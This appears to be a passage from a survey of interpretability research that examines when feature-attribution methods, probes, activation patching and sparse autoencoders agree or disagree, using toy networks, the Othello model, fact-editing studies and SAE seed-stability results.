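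Agreement between methods on the tabular data closely matched their mathematical relationships. The gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input with integrated gradients. In Han and colleagues' framework, the first method in each pair is a limiting case of the second. Methods from different pairs consistently disagreed. But related methods did not always agree. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 on photographs divided into large regions, but agreed much less on text.

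In a separate study, 25 people saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP 66.7 per cent of the time when it was an option, and gradient × input 7.0 per cent. Common reasons were that one method had a better theory or a more recent paper, or that its explanation matched their intuition. Krishna and colleagues report that 86 per cent of the 14 practitioners who responded either used arbitrary rules of thumb to resolve disagreements in their own work or didn't know how to resolve them. With so few respondents, this figure is only a rough guide.

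### Agreement as a test of quality

Some researchers have used agreement to grade explanation methods. In 2019 Jain and Wallace argued that attention weights, which control how much a language model draws on each word, are poor explanations, partly because they correlated weakly with other methods. Researchers later cited higher correlations as evidence that they had improved attention-based explanations.

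Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, tested whether established methods agree well enough to serve as a standard. They compared LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two versions of SHAP on 500 texts from each of five datasets. The models were a BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads text in order, and DistilBERT, a small transformer. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

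The average τ was 0.27, so two methods ordered about 63 per cent of word pairs the same way, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The average was 0.43 for the BiLSTM but only 0.11 for DistilBERT. These averages exclude comparisons between a method and the SHAP variant derived from it, because their similar algorithms would bias the result. On one set of film reviews, integrated gradients and its SHAP variant had a τ of 0.97 for the BiLSTM, so including such pairs would have made the methods look much more consistent.

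Neely and colleagues conclude that agreement between methods is not a suitable test of their quality. Grading by agreement assumes that there is one ideal ranking and that better methods come closer to it. But a ranking captures only part of a model's behaviour, and several rankings may be equally faithful. If two words together create a contradiction, for example, there may be no fact about which matters more. Neely and colleagues recommend testing each method directly, and using rank correlation to grade methods only when the correct ranking is known.

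Their argument is strongest against treating agreement as a score to maximise. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) shows how easily this can happen, because its method lets developers control the amount of disagreement when they train a model. An auditor who rewarded agreement would favour a model trained to reduce disagreement, even if its explanations were no more accurate. But the argument doesn't rule out agreement as evidence when the methods have different weaknesses. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which studies flood detection in radar images, reasonably concludes that strong disagreement is a warning to run more checks, but that methods can agree and still be wrong.

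### A wrong method or a different question

When two methods disagree, at least one may be wrong, or they may be answering different questions. The fire alarm that reports the higher of two readings is a clear case of different questions. At (1.00, 0.99), the gradient and the effect of losing a sensor were both exact but different. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients and the Shapley value give two more exact answers:

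| Method | Scores | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | How does the output respond to a slight change in each reading? |
| Integrated gradients | (1.00, 0) | How does each reading contribute as both rise together from zero? |
| Occlusion | (0.01, 0) | How far does the output fall if one sensor fails? |
| Shapley value | (0.505, 0.495) | What does each reading add on average, over both orders of adding them? |

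The second sensor seems irrelevant in three rows and almost as important as the first sensor in the remaining row, but every score is correct. In the investor's model, even the order reverses. The gradient ranks the second investment higher because another dollar there earns almost ten times as much. Gradient × input ranks the first higher because most of her capital comes from it. She should use the gradient to decide where to put her next dollar, and gradient × input to see where her capital came from.

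To find out which kind of disagreement they have, researchers can first make the methods' questions match. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a short protocol:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, such as words or pixels.
2. Compare their baselines and their ways of removing features.
3. Estimate each method's sampling error by comparing it with a longer run.
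4. Call the disagreement substantive only if these checks find no difference that could explain it.

Feature-attribution methods can disagree even about a feature that enters the model only as a linear term, if they remove it differently. In an example from *GRANITE* (2026), such a feature is correlated with a second one. If a method replaces the first feature's value without regard to the second, the first feature's score reflects the linear term alone. If the method chooses replacements that are consistent with the second feature, the score also includes part of the second feature's effect.

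Matching the questions can make agreement less useful for triangulation, because two methods that make all the same choices compute the same quantity. A disagreement between them reveals an error, but their agreement provides little evidence. Agreement between methods that make different choices can provide more evidence, but their disagreements are harder to interpret.

Researchers can also test each method on the question it is meant to answer. Ancona and colleagues did this for a network that classified a handwritten 0. Integrated gradients highlighted the empty centre of the digit, and occlusion did not. The researchers then removed pixels one at a time, starting with those each method scored highest. Removing the pixels chosen by occlusion had more effect at first, but after about 20 pixels, removing those chosen by integrated gradients had more. This supports the idea that the methods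 answer different questions, since occlusion is meant to measure the effect of single pixels and integrated gradients captures the joint effect of many. If a method had poorly predicted the effects of the kind of change it is meant to measure, that would be evidence that it was wrong.

One of Neely and colleagues' results is harder to explain by saying that the methods answer different questions. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both divide up the difference between the model's output on the text and its output on the baseline. On the film reviews, the τ between them was 0.87 for the BiLSTM but 0.05 for DistilBERT. DeepLIFT may be the cause, because Ancona and colleagues found that it can fail in networks that multiply activations together, as a transformer's attention does. But a BiLSTM also multiplies activations, and the two methods agreed on that model. A test where the correct scores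 are known would be more decisive, and *XAI-Units* (2025) provides a set of them.

### Choosing the explanation that suits the provider

Disagreement also lets the organisation that supplies an explanation choose which one to give. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, by Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, describes three ways a bank could exploit this without changing its model or data. It could switch to another method, change the method's settings, or rerun a method that involves randomness until it gets an explanation it likes. A bank that discriminates could tell a rejected applicant that doubling her income would have got her the loan, and not mention that belonging to another demographic group would have done so too. The statement about income can be true, so checking its accuracy would not reveal the omission.

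Goethals and colleagues illustrate how much choice a provider has over explanations with an applicant refused credit in an Australian dataset. They ran ten algorithms that look for counterfactual explanations, meaning changes to the application that would have reversed the decision. One algorithm found none, one changed only whether the applicant had a bank account, and one changed only the figure for other investments. Goethals and colleagues say that every feature can appear in the explanation if the provider switches algorithms, but in this example that is true only because one algorithm changed all fourteen features at once, including the applicant's sex. Still, a bank could easily avoid mentioning sex, and at least one of the algorithms lets the provider specify in advance which features may appear.

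Independence between methods makes this problem worse. Suppose a refusal depended partly on the applicant's neighbourhood, and each method has a 0.8 probability of revealing this. A bank that must use one fixed method conceals it with probability 0.2. If the bank can choose from five independent methods, the probability that at least one conceals it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 0.67. With ten methods it is 0.89. If the methods always gave the same answer, having more of them would not help the bank conceal it.

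Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared models on 24 datasets and found that models with identical predictions could have substantially different attributions. Attributions agreed much more between models of the same type, such as two tree-based models, than between models of different types. Although this disagreement is between models rather than methods, a bank could use it in the same way by picking the equally accurate model whose explanations look best.

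Requiring the bank to commit to a method, baseline and settings before it sees any results would remove much of this freedom. Publishing the results of several methods would also help, as long as nobody averages them into one map. Neither remedy guarantees that an outsider learns much about the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that an auditor learns nothing about a complex model from an explanation of a single decision unless the developer also asserts that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable nearby. The paper gives this as a reason to doubt that such methods, in their current form, are appropriate under the European Union's AI Act.

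## Are probing, patching and sparse dictionaries independent of one another?

Many feature-attribution methods agree because they compute nearly the same thing. Probes, activation patching and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) share less mathematics, so their agreement ought to be better evidence. But researchers often run them on the same sentences with the same expectations, and sometimes use one method to choose what another tests.

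### What each method estimates

Joshi and colleagues classify interpretability evidence using computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. The lowest rung is association, such as whether certain activations tend to accompany a model's refusals. The middle rung is intervention, such as whether changing those activations changes how often the model refuses. The top rung concerns a single case, such as whether the model would have refused this particular prompt if one activation had been different. Probes and SAEs provide evidence of association, and patching provides evidence about interventions. Claims on the top rung also need assumptions about what would have stayed the same.

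A toy network shows how the three methods can all be right and still pick out different things. Suppose it has three internal units with activations (c, 0, c), where c is 1 for a positive film review and −1 for a negative one. Its output is

2a₂ + a₃,

which equals c for every review.

- A probe that reads only unit 1 predicts the sentiment perfectly, although unit 1 has no effect on the output. A probe that reads only unit 3 does equally well.
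- Patching unit 3 from a positive review into a negative one raises the output from −1 to 1. Patching unit 1 or unit 2 changes nothing.
- An SAE can rewrite every activation with two dictionary entries, one along (1, 0, 1) for positive reviews and one along (−1, 0, −1) for negative ones. It treats units 1 and 3 as a single thing because they always vary together.

Real models can resemble unit 1. In 2021 Elazar and colleagues took BERT, an older language model, and removed properties that probes could read from its activations. Removing phrase boundaries barely affected BERT's word predictions, while removing parts of speech made them much worse. Joshi and colleagues note that a probe's accuracy in reading a property was not correlated with how much the model relied on that property.

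Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, measured how well association predicts the effects of intervention in four pairs of a language model and an SAE. They fitted a line relating each dictionary entry's activation to the model's output, used the slope to predict the effect of setting the entry to zero, and then set the entry to zero. Among entries where zeroing had an effect, the prediction had the right sign in only 17 to 35 per cent of cases. That is worse than guessing, probably in part because they fitted the line using only the last token of the prompt. If an entry is active only on earlier tokens, the line predicts no change.

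Predictions from the model's gradient had the right sign in 91 to 97 per cent of cases. But the gradient is a first-order approximation of the same intervention's effect, so this agreement shows that the approximation is good and adds little evidence for any particular entry.

Guo and colleagues also prove that collecting more natural text does not generally solve the problem. Two networks can give the same output on every naturally occurring activation and still respond differently to an intervention. For example, a network whose output is a₃ would match the toy network on every review, but setting unit 2 to 1 would change the output of only one of them.

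### The assumptions behind a causal claim

Researchers cannot conclude that they have found a mechanism without assumptions that their measurements do not test. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists the common ones. Its list for probing covers studies that also remove the probed information from the model.

| Method | What it estimates | What must also be true for it to identify a mechanism |
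|---|---|---|
| Probe | How well a simple classifier can predict a property from the activations | The property is concentrated in a small part of the activations, the removal gets rid of all of it, and the change in behaviour reflects that property |
| Activation patching | How the output changes when the experimenter replaces an activation | The components tested include every route to the behaviour, the patch does not open an unused route, and the output measure captures the behaviour |
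| SAE | A dictionary that can rebuild the activations from a few entries at a time | The entries are the units the model itself uses, none can be split further, each stands for one concept, and none that matters is missing |

Some of these assumptions fail in practice. Leask and colleagues, cited by Lin and Liu, compared SAEs of different sizes trained on the same model. About a third of the entries in the larger dictionary were absent from the smaller one, and entries in the larger dictionary could be broken down into combinations of entries from the smaller one. The two dictionaries probably can't both be the model's own list of concepts.

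Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers and found that none had a section on its identification assumptions. In five of the ten, a validation score stood in for those assumptions. They also report finding no such section in 30 more papers, but the coders read only those papers' titles, abstracts and basic details. You can't tell from an abstract whether a paper has such a section, so the ten-paper audit is better evidence. Even so, that sample is small, and Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately.

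### Errors that the methods share

Probing, patching and sparse dictionaries rely on assumptions different enough that they cannot all fail in the same ways. They still share some sources of error, which depend on how a researcher uses each method.

| Source of error | Probe | Activation patching | SAE | Shared by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The contrast dataset: the two groups of texts also differ in something irrelevant | Yes | Yes, if the prompt pairs have the same flaw | Not in training, but yes if the dataset is used to choose or name an entry | Potentially all three |
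| The assumption that concepts are linear directions | Yes, for a linear probe | Only when patching along a direction | Yes | Linear probes, SAEs and directional patching |
| Activations outside the normal range | No | Yes | Only when someone edits an entry | Patching and SAE editing |
| Dormant pathways: the change acts through a route the model does not normally use | No | Yes | Only when someone edits an entry | Patching and SAE editing |
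| The analyst's prior hypothesis | Yes, in the choice of labels | Yes, in the choice of prompts and output measure | Little in training, but yes in choosing and naming entries | Potentially all three |

The contrast dataset is the easiest source of error to overlook because it can affect every method even when the mathematics is sound. Joshi and colleagues describe a dictionary entry that seems to represent honesty because it is active on honest statements and inactive on dishonest ones. If the honest statements are also more formal, the entry could represent formality instead. To tell which, a researcher needs texts in which honesty and formality vary independently. Probing and patching could go wrong in the same way, for example if the film reviews being contrasted also differ in length.

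Activations outside the normal range are mainly a problem for interventions. Guo and colleagues compared steering edits, which add a multiple of a direction to the activations, with the range of variation among their evaluation prompts. In the median case, nearly all of the edit lay outside that range. Each group had at most eleven prompts, which can vary in at most ten dimensions, so the edited activations might still occur in other text. But those prompts gave no evidence of how the model would respond to the edits. Results can also depend on the choice of intervention. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) cites evidence that scores for how well a circuit reproduces a behaviour vary with the method used to disable the rest of the network.

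Probing and whole-component patching overlap the least, provided the researcher uses different texts for each. Patching a whole component does not assume the concept is a direction, and probing does not create unusual activations. An SAE trained on general text can be a useful third method if the researcher has its entries described before anyone doing so sees the contrast dataset. If she instead searches thousands of entries for the one that best separates positive from negative reviews, she has in effect trained another probe on those reviews.

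### An oddity of the activations

The model itself can also be a source of error. Many language models have massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few tokens. These values often depend very little on the text. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that massive activations caused between 70 and 99.9 per cent of the variance in the middle layers of the models they studied to lie along one direction.

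A dominant direction of variance makes SAEs look more accurate than they are. If that direction accounts for a proportion w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, the error on the remaining variance is about 1/(1 − w) times the reported error. In GPT-2, w is 0.97, so the factor is about 33. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but missed 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction.

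The oddity also affects ablation, the usual check on whether an SAE's entries matter. An SAE can rebuild the dominant direction from several entries that each point partly in other directions, as long as those other parts cancel. For example, two entries that contribute (5, 2) and (5, −2) add up to (10, 0). Removing the second leaves (5, 2), which halves the dominant part and adds an error of 2 in the other direction.

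Delisle and Tan found that this kind of error caused most of the damage. In the four models where they tested it, removing only the part of an entry outside the dominant direction reproduced 88 to 100 per cent of the damage from removing the whole entry. Ablation therefore ranked such entries among the most important in the dictionary, although most did not reappear when the SAE was retrained from a different seed. If a researcher found an entry with an SAE and confirmed its importance by ablation, the two results would agree, but both would reflect how that particular SAE happened to divide up the dominant direction.

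Delisle and Tan tested only SAEs, but the same large values can affect other methods. They cite earlier work showing that a few dimensions dominate the cosine similarity between activations. For example, (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9999, although they share only the large value. The large values affect principal component analysis by definition, since it looks for the direction with the most variance. They could also affect k-means, because they dominate the distances between points.

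Massive activations should affect contrast-based methods less. If two matched prompts have the same massive activation at the same token, patching activations from one prompt into the other leaves it unchanged. Setting a component to zero is riskier because it can remove a massive activation that the model depends on. A probe gains little from a value that is the same for both labels, so an SAE is more likely to share this kind of error with principal component analysis than with a probe.

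The simplest test is to remove the dominant direction and run the methods again. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on the remaining activations and added the dominant direction back afterwards, which also made the reconstructions more accurate. Leaving out the first token is easier but less reliable. It reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97 to 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share remained 99.7 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B.

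### The board inside an Othello model

The board game Othello is the best-known case where probes, interventions and dictionaries have all been applied to one question. Players place discs on an eight-by-eight board, and trapped discs change colour, so a list of moves does not directly show who holds each square. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on lists of legal moves, without showing it a board, to find out whether it would keep track of the board anyway.

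They first trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Non-linear probes were wrong as little as 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. This difference largely rules out the possibility that the probe works out the board itself from information about the moves that would pass through any network of that shape. The model could still hold the information without using it.

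Li and colleagues tested that possibility by adjusting the activations until the probe's output for one square changed. They then compared the model's predicted moves before and after the adjustment with the legal moves on the altered board. The intervention reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked equally well for boards that no legal game could produce, which is evidence against the idea that the model had memorised positions.

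Linear probes were wrong about 20 per cent of the time, which suggested that the model did not represent the board linearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the errors came from labelling squares by black and white. The model instead represents squares as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. With these labels, linear probes were highly accurate, and adding the directions they found changed the model's predicted moves as expected. This ruled out the explanation that the non-linear probe, rather than the model, had computed the board state. The analysts' prior hypothesis had clearly caused the error, since black and white are the natural categories for a person looking at the board.

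An SAE doesn't receive the board labels during training, so finding the squares in its dictionary would count against the suspicion that they appear only because researchers trained probes to look for them. Robert Huben reported in 2024 that SAEs found only 9 of 180 board-state features. Karvonen and colleagues did better later that year in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, but their SAEs still fell short of linear probes. One plausible explanation for the shortfall is a weakness in the SAEs, since interventions along the probes' directions do work. Another is that the model doesn't use single squares as its units.

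Critics mostly accept that the activations contain the board and that changing them affects the predicted moves. They dispute whether this amounts to a model of the game. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) argues that the network relies on many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board, rather than a compact algorithm. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, retrained such models to output boards and found that incorrect boards often still had the correct set of legal moves. This suggests that the models track what they need to predict moves and may ignore differences between boards that don't affect which moves are legal.

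The probes test whether the information is there, and the interventions test whether it matters. Both sides of this dispute expect both to be true, so the results don't settle it. The two methods are also not fully independent, because Li and colleagues used the probe to decide how to change the activations, and a mistake in the probe would have affected the intervention. But the intervention could still have failed, so its success is evidence that the probe had found something the model uses.

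### Locating a fact and editing it

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find where a language model stores facts. They gave the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and added noise to the words "Space Needle" so that it no longer answered correctly. They then restored the original activations one at a time and measured how far the right answer recovered. The results pointed to the feed-forward layers in the middle of the network. When Meng and colleagues edited the weights of one of these layers, the model gave a new answer that they had chosen. The successful edit seemed at first to confirm the tracing results.

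Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether edits worked less well outside the layers that tracing identified. For each fact, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of an edit there, and found almost no relationship. Edits often succeeded at layers where tracing gave no sign that the fact was stored. They tried other versions of the editing task, including some designed to resemble tracing more closely. In one version, the tracing results slightly helped to predict success, but the choice of layer was a far better predictor.

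For example, suppose three layers add 0.5, 3 and 0.5 to the model's preference for the right city over a wrong one, for a total of 4. Tracing correctly finds that the middle layer contributes the most. But an edit that makes the first layer contribute −5 changes the total to −5 + 3 + 0.5 = −1.5, and the model now gives the wrong city. Tracing measures how much a layer contributed to the original answer, so it doesn't show whether editing that layer can override the answer.

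Hase and colleagues' result therefore shows that a successful edit is poor evidence for the location, but not that tracing gives the wrong location. On Schupbach's account, a second method helps if a rival hypothesis predicts a different result from it. The rival hypothesis here is that the fact is stored in some other layer, in which case the edit would probably have succeeded too.

### Patching through a dormant pathway

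In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) suggested a mechanism for the mismatch between tracing and editing. They showed that patching along a direction can change the output through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that the misleading direction combines a part that varies with the concept but is disconnected from the output and a part that affects the output but is normally dormant.

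Units 1 and 2 of the toy network are examples of these two parts. Consider the direction u = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines them and leaves out unit 3. A negative review gives a = (−1, 0, −1), and the stored activation from a positive review is a₀ = (1, 0, 1). Patching along u gives

a + ((a₀ − a)·u)u = (−1, 0, −1) + (1, 1, 0) = (0, 1, −1),

and the new output is 2 × 1 − 1 = 1.

The output has changed from −1 to 1, as it would if the experimenter had patched unit 3, but unit 3 still has its original value. The patch took the difference in sentiment from unit 1 and wrote it into unit 2, which is otherwise zero for every review.

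A probe would not reveal the mistake. Positive reviews score 0.71 along u and negative ones score −0.71, so u separates them perfectly. Probing and patching therefore agree on a direction that does not reflect how the network produces its answer. Patching the two parts of u separately does reveal the mistake, because neither has any effect alone. An SAE would also help, since unit 2 never varies in the data and including it in a dictionary entry would not improve the SAE's reconstruction.

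Methods that search for the most effective direction are especially prone to this error. Tigges and colleagues compared five methods for finding a sentiment direction, and distributed alignment search (DAS) had by far the largest patching effects. Some of that advantage could come from dormant pathways, and effect size alone can't rule this out.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion. They argue that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet the definition, so a test based on it would reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues themselves accept. They also attribute the illusions found in real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. The two sides overlap, since Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the 2024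 version of the original paper.

The reply is a good reason not to dismiss a direction just because part of it is disconnected. Whether a part counts as dormant also depends on the prompts, because a unit that is inactive on film reviews may be active on legal documents. But the reply does not justify inferring a natural mechanism from a successful patch, and in the toy network that inference is wrong for u. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly treat a controlled effect as evidence about the manipulation and ask for further evidence about the unmodified computation. They add that the opposite error is also possible, because removing a pathway the model uses may change nothing if the model has redundant pathways.

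### Pipelines and separate analyses

Papers that use several methods often arrange them in a pipeline. An SAE supplies candidate entries, a probe or a correlation selects the promising ones, and an ablation tests them. This is efficient, and the ablation can rule out the possibility that an entry carries information the model never uses. But the methods have not reached the same answer independently, because each later step is applied only to the output of the earlier ones.

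What counts as agreement depends on whether the two methods are run separately or one is run only on what the other selected. Suppose a probe selects 10 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, and patching, run separately on all 144, also selects 10. Two random lists of 10 would share about 0.7 heads on average (10 × 10/144), and would share four or more only about 0.2 per cent of the time, so even four shared heads would be far more than expected by chance. Now suppose the researcher patches only the 10 heads that the probe selected and finds that 6 of them matter. She can't tell whether 6 is a lot until she patches some of the other 134. If 60 per cent of those matter too, the probe was no better than random selection at finding heads that matter.

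*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites a 2026 study in which random SAE baselines did as well as fully trained SAEs on two common tests, one based on probing and one based on causal editing. If random baselines also pass both tests, a trained SAE's passes are not evidence that training has found the model's concepts, even though the tests use different kinds of method.

Researchers can make a pipeline more informative by testing the selected components on new data and also testing some that the earlier step rejected. Guo and colleagues did the first when they selected dictionary entries in several ways and compared the effects of ablating them on held-out prompts. The entries selected by gradient had larger average effects than those selected by correlation or by a probe. This result is useful for choosing what to edit, but we should expect selection by gradient to do well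 because a gradient is a natural predictor of an ablation's effect.

### Requiring methods to converge

Some researchers would accept a claim only if methods from different families agree on it. Mechanistic Validity, an online framework for assessing claims about circuits, has the most detailed proposal. Its page *Criterion C5 — Convergent Validity* requires at least two methods from different families to select mostly the same components, so two versions of ablation don't count. For circuits of up to 20 components, it suggests that the Jaccard similarity (the number of components both methods select divided by the number at least one selects) should be at least 0.5. The framework's page on philosophy of science also recommends Campbell and Fiske's matrix for comparing methods across several circuits.

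If two methods select almost entirely different components, the requirement sensibly obliges researchers to report this as a main result and investigate it. The framework's own project found almost no overlap between a circuit identified from the model's weights and one identified by attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching. Averaging the two lists would have hidden this disagreement. The page gives three possible reasons for it: one method is faulty, the methods respond to different real properties, or the circuit is too loosely defined.

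The threshold of 0.5 is harder to defend, because a fixed threshold accounts for how much the lists overlap but not for how surprising the overlap would be if the claim were false. Two lists of 10 heads that share 6 have a similarity of 6/14, or 0.43, and fail, although such an overlap would almost never occur by chance. Two methods that make the same mistake because of a flawed dataset could easily pass.

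The framework's page *Verdict Tier 4* comes closer to what the argument for agreement needs. It reserves the verdict "Triangulated" for claims supported by methods whose failures do not overlap, and withdraws the verdict if the methods turn out to share a hidden assumption. Its leading candidate for this verdict is the induction head, an attention head that helps a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. The evidence includes attention patterns, weight analysis, ablation and changes during training. These kinds of evidence differ enough that a problem with ablation would not undermine the weight analysis.

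Its other example is less convincing. It includes the attention heads that three analyses of GPT-2 small agree on for the task of completing a sentence with the right name. One analysis was manual and relied heavily on patching, another used an automated form of patching, and the third used an approximation to it. The page's own rule is that variants of patching are closer to replication than triangulation, so this agreement should not count as triangulation.

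The framework is also inconsistent about stability. The table of methods on the convergence page includes bootstrap stability, which measures whether a result survives resampling of the data. Under the table's rule, any two methods from different rows make a valid test. Taken literally, this would allow a patching result to be confirmed by its own stability. Another page, *The Five Validity Types*, ranks "Triangulated" below "Mechanistically supported", while the page on verdicts ranks it above. The framework therefore does not settle how agreement between families compares with thorough testing by other means.

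Other proposals use similar words for different requirements. Long (2025), in *Triangulation as an Acceptance Rule for Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability*, requires that removing a circuit damages the behaviour, that the circuit is sufficient to produce it, and that the result holds when the input is reworded or translated without changing its meaning. These are good tests, but they combine interventions with stability and don't require a second family of methods. The checklist for minimal-circuit claims in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) covers necessity, sufficiency, held-out data, comparison with null baselines and different random seeds, but not agreement with a separately run method.

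Lamsiyah and colleagues instead vary the evidence they require with the type of claim. A description of what an SAE entry means needs tests on difficult examples that could prove it wrong. A claim that the entry is part of a mechanism needs controls for the SAE's reconstruction error and tests of alternative pathways. A claim that the entry predicts some outcome may not need a second family of methods if the prediction holds on new data and beats a suitable baseline.

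Joshi and colleagues point out that whether methods agree is a separate question from whether any of them is right, and probably an easier one. If researchers can't test the methods on a model with a planted mechanism, they can at least name the errors that could have produced their first result and choose a second method that avoids them. This makes better use of a second method than a general rule that two families of methods must agree. For an attention head that appears to carry sentiment, patching the whole head on new prompts would test both whether the model uses it and whether the original reviews were misleading. Patching along the probe's own direction with the same reviews would not rule out that the reviews were misleading.

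## What changing the random seed, the settings or the model shows

A researcher who has only one method can still repeat her analysis with a new random seed for the tool, with different settings, or on a retrained copy of the model. Papers report all three as robustness checks, but what a changed result means depends on what stayed the same. Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, use "robustness" when the model stays fixed and "stability" when it changes, but they note that other authors use the words inconsistently.

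| What changes | What stays fixed | What a changed result can mean |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's random seed | The model, the data and the settings | The tool has several acceptable answers, or it failed to find a good one |
| The analyst's settings | The model | The result depends on an arbitrary choice, or the settings measure different quantities |
| The model, through retraining | The tool and its settings | The two models work differently, or the tool is unstable |

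### A new seed for a sparse autoencoder

The random seed determines the initial weights of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 dictionary entries, on one layer of the small language model Pythia-160M. Both were trained on the same data in the same order, and only the seed differed.

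The entries have no natural order, so entry 12 in one dictionary may correspond to entry 9,000 in the other. Paulo and Belrose matched them as follows:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between every entry in one dictionary and every entry in the other.
2. Pair the entries one to one so that the average similarity is as high as possible. A standard procedure, the Hungarian algorithm, finds this pairing.
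3. Do this once for the encoder vectors, which determine when an entry is active, and once for the decoder vectors, which are the directions used to rebuild the activation.
4. Count an entry as shared if it has the same partner in both pairings and a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

Only 42 per cent of the entries were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 entries trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, 30 per cent were shared. Overlap fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training.

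Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. About 35 per cent of the entries in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. If every entry had the same 0.42 probability of appearing in another SAE, only 0.58⁸, or 1.3 per cent, would be missing from all eight. So the entries must differ greatly in how repeatable they are, with some recurring in almost every run and others in almost none.

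### Artefacts or a sample of valid entries

An entry that never recurs could be an artefact of one random seed. Or the model may have more valid directions than a dictionary can hold, so each SAE finds a different selection.

Paulo and Belrose found some support for the second reading, because many unshared entries had clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting when it would be active, but its similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. However, they picked such examples because they had good descriptions, and entries shared by more SAEs had better scores on average. They conclude that an SAE provides a useful way to divide up the activations but doesn't give a complete list of the features a model uses.

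Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, they argue that researchers can make SAEs consistent and should routinely measure consistency. They also pair entries one to one, but they report the average similarity of the pairs, which was about 0.80 for their best SAEs on Pythia-160M. This is compatible with the 42 per cent, which is a share of entries rather than an average. For example, if half the pairs score 1.0 and half score 0.6, the average is 0.80 but only half pass a threshold of 0.7. Song and colleagues also used dictionaries half the size, took activations from a different part of the model, and selected the training settings that gave the most consistent results. Even so, about one pair in six scored below 0.58.

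Rare entries were the least consistent, with an average similarity of 0.51 for the rarest group and 0.96 for the most common. A concept that rarely appears in ordinary text, such as a particular kind of deception, may therefore be among the hardest to find reliably.

Song and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data built from 80 known directions. SAEs with 160 dictionary entries recovered the known directions almost perfectly, with an average similarity of 0.95, but agreed less with one another, at 0.77. They infer that spare capacity lets each run learn a different but individually valid dictionary. But the 0.95 counts only the best match for each known direction, so it covers 80 of the 160 entries. The runs may differ mainly in the other 80, whose validity this score does not measure. When the SAEs had 80 entries for 800 known directions, recovery fell to 0.75 and agreement to 0.60.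 Low agreement between seeds can therefore come from a dictionary that is either too large or too small.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report evidence for both readings in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2. About 52 per cent of entries recurred in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent recurred in at most 5 per cent. The entries that rarely recurred had little effect. Removing them did much less damage to the SAE's reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions than removing stable entries, even when the researchers removed four times as many. The descriptions of these rarely recurring entries were more often about word fragments than about phrases or broader meanings.

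But the unstable entries were not random noise. Taken together, they occupied a region of the activation space that was similar from run to run. The SAEs may have found the same region and divided it up along different axes. For example, these two sets of directions describe the same three-dimensional space:

(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1), and

(2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3.

Either set can rebuild any point in the space exactly, but the highest similarity between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is 2/3, so none would count as shared at a threshold of 0.7. In a case like this, the region could be a real part of the model's representation even though no single entry is. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data but acknowledge that it may not explain every unstable entry in a real model.

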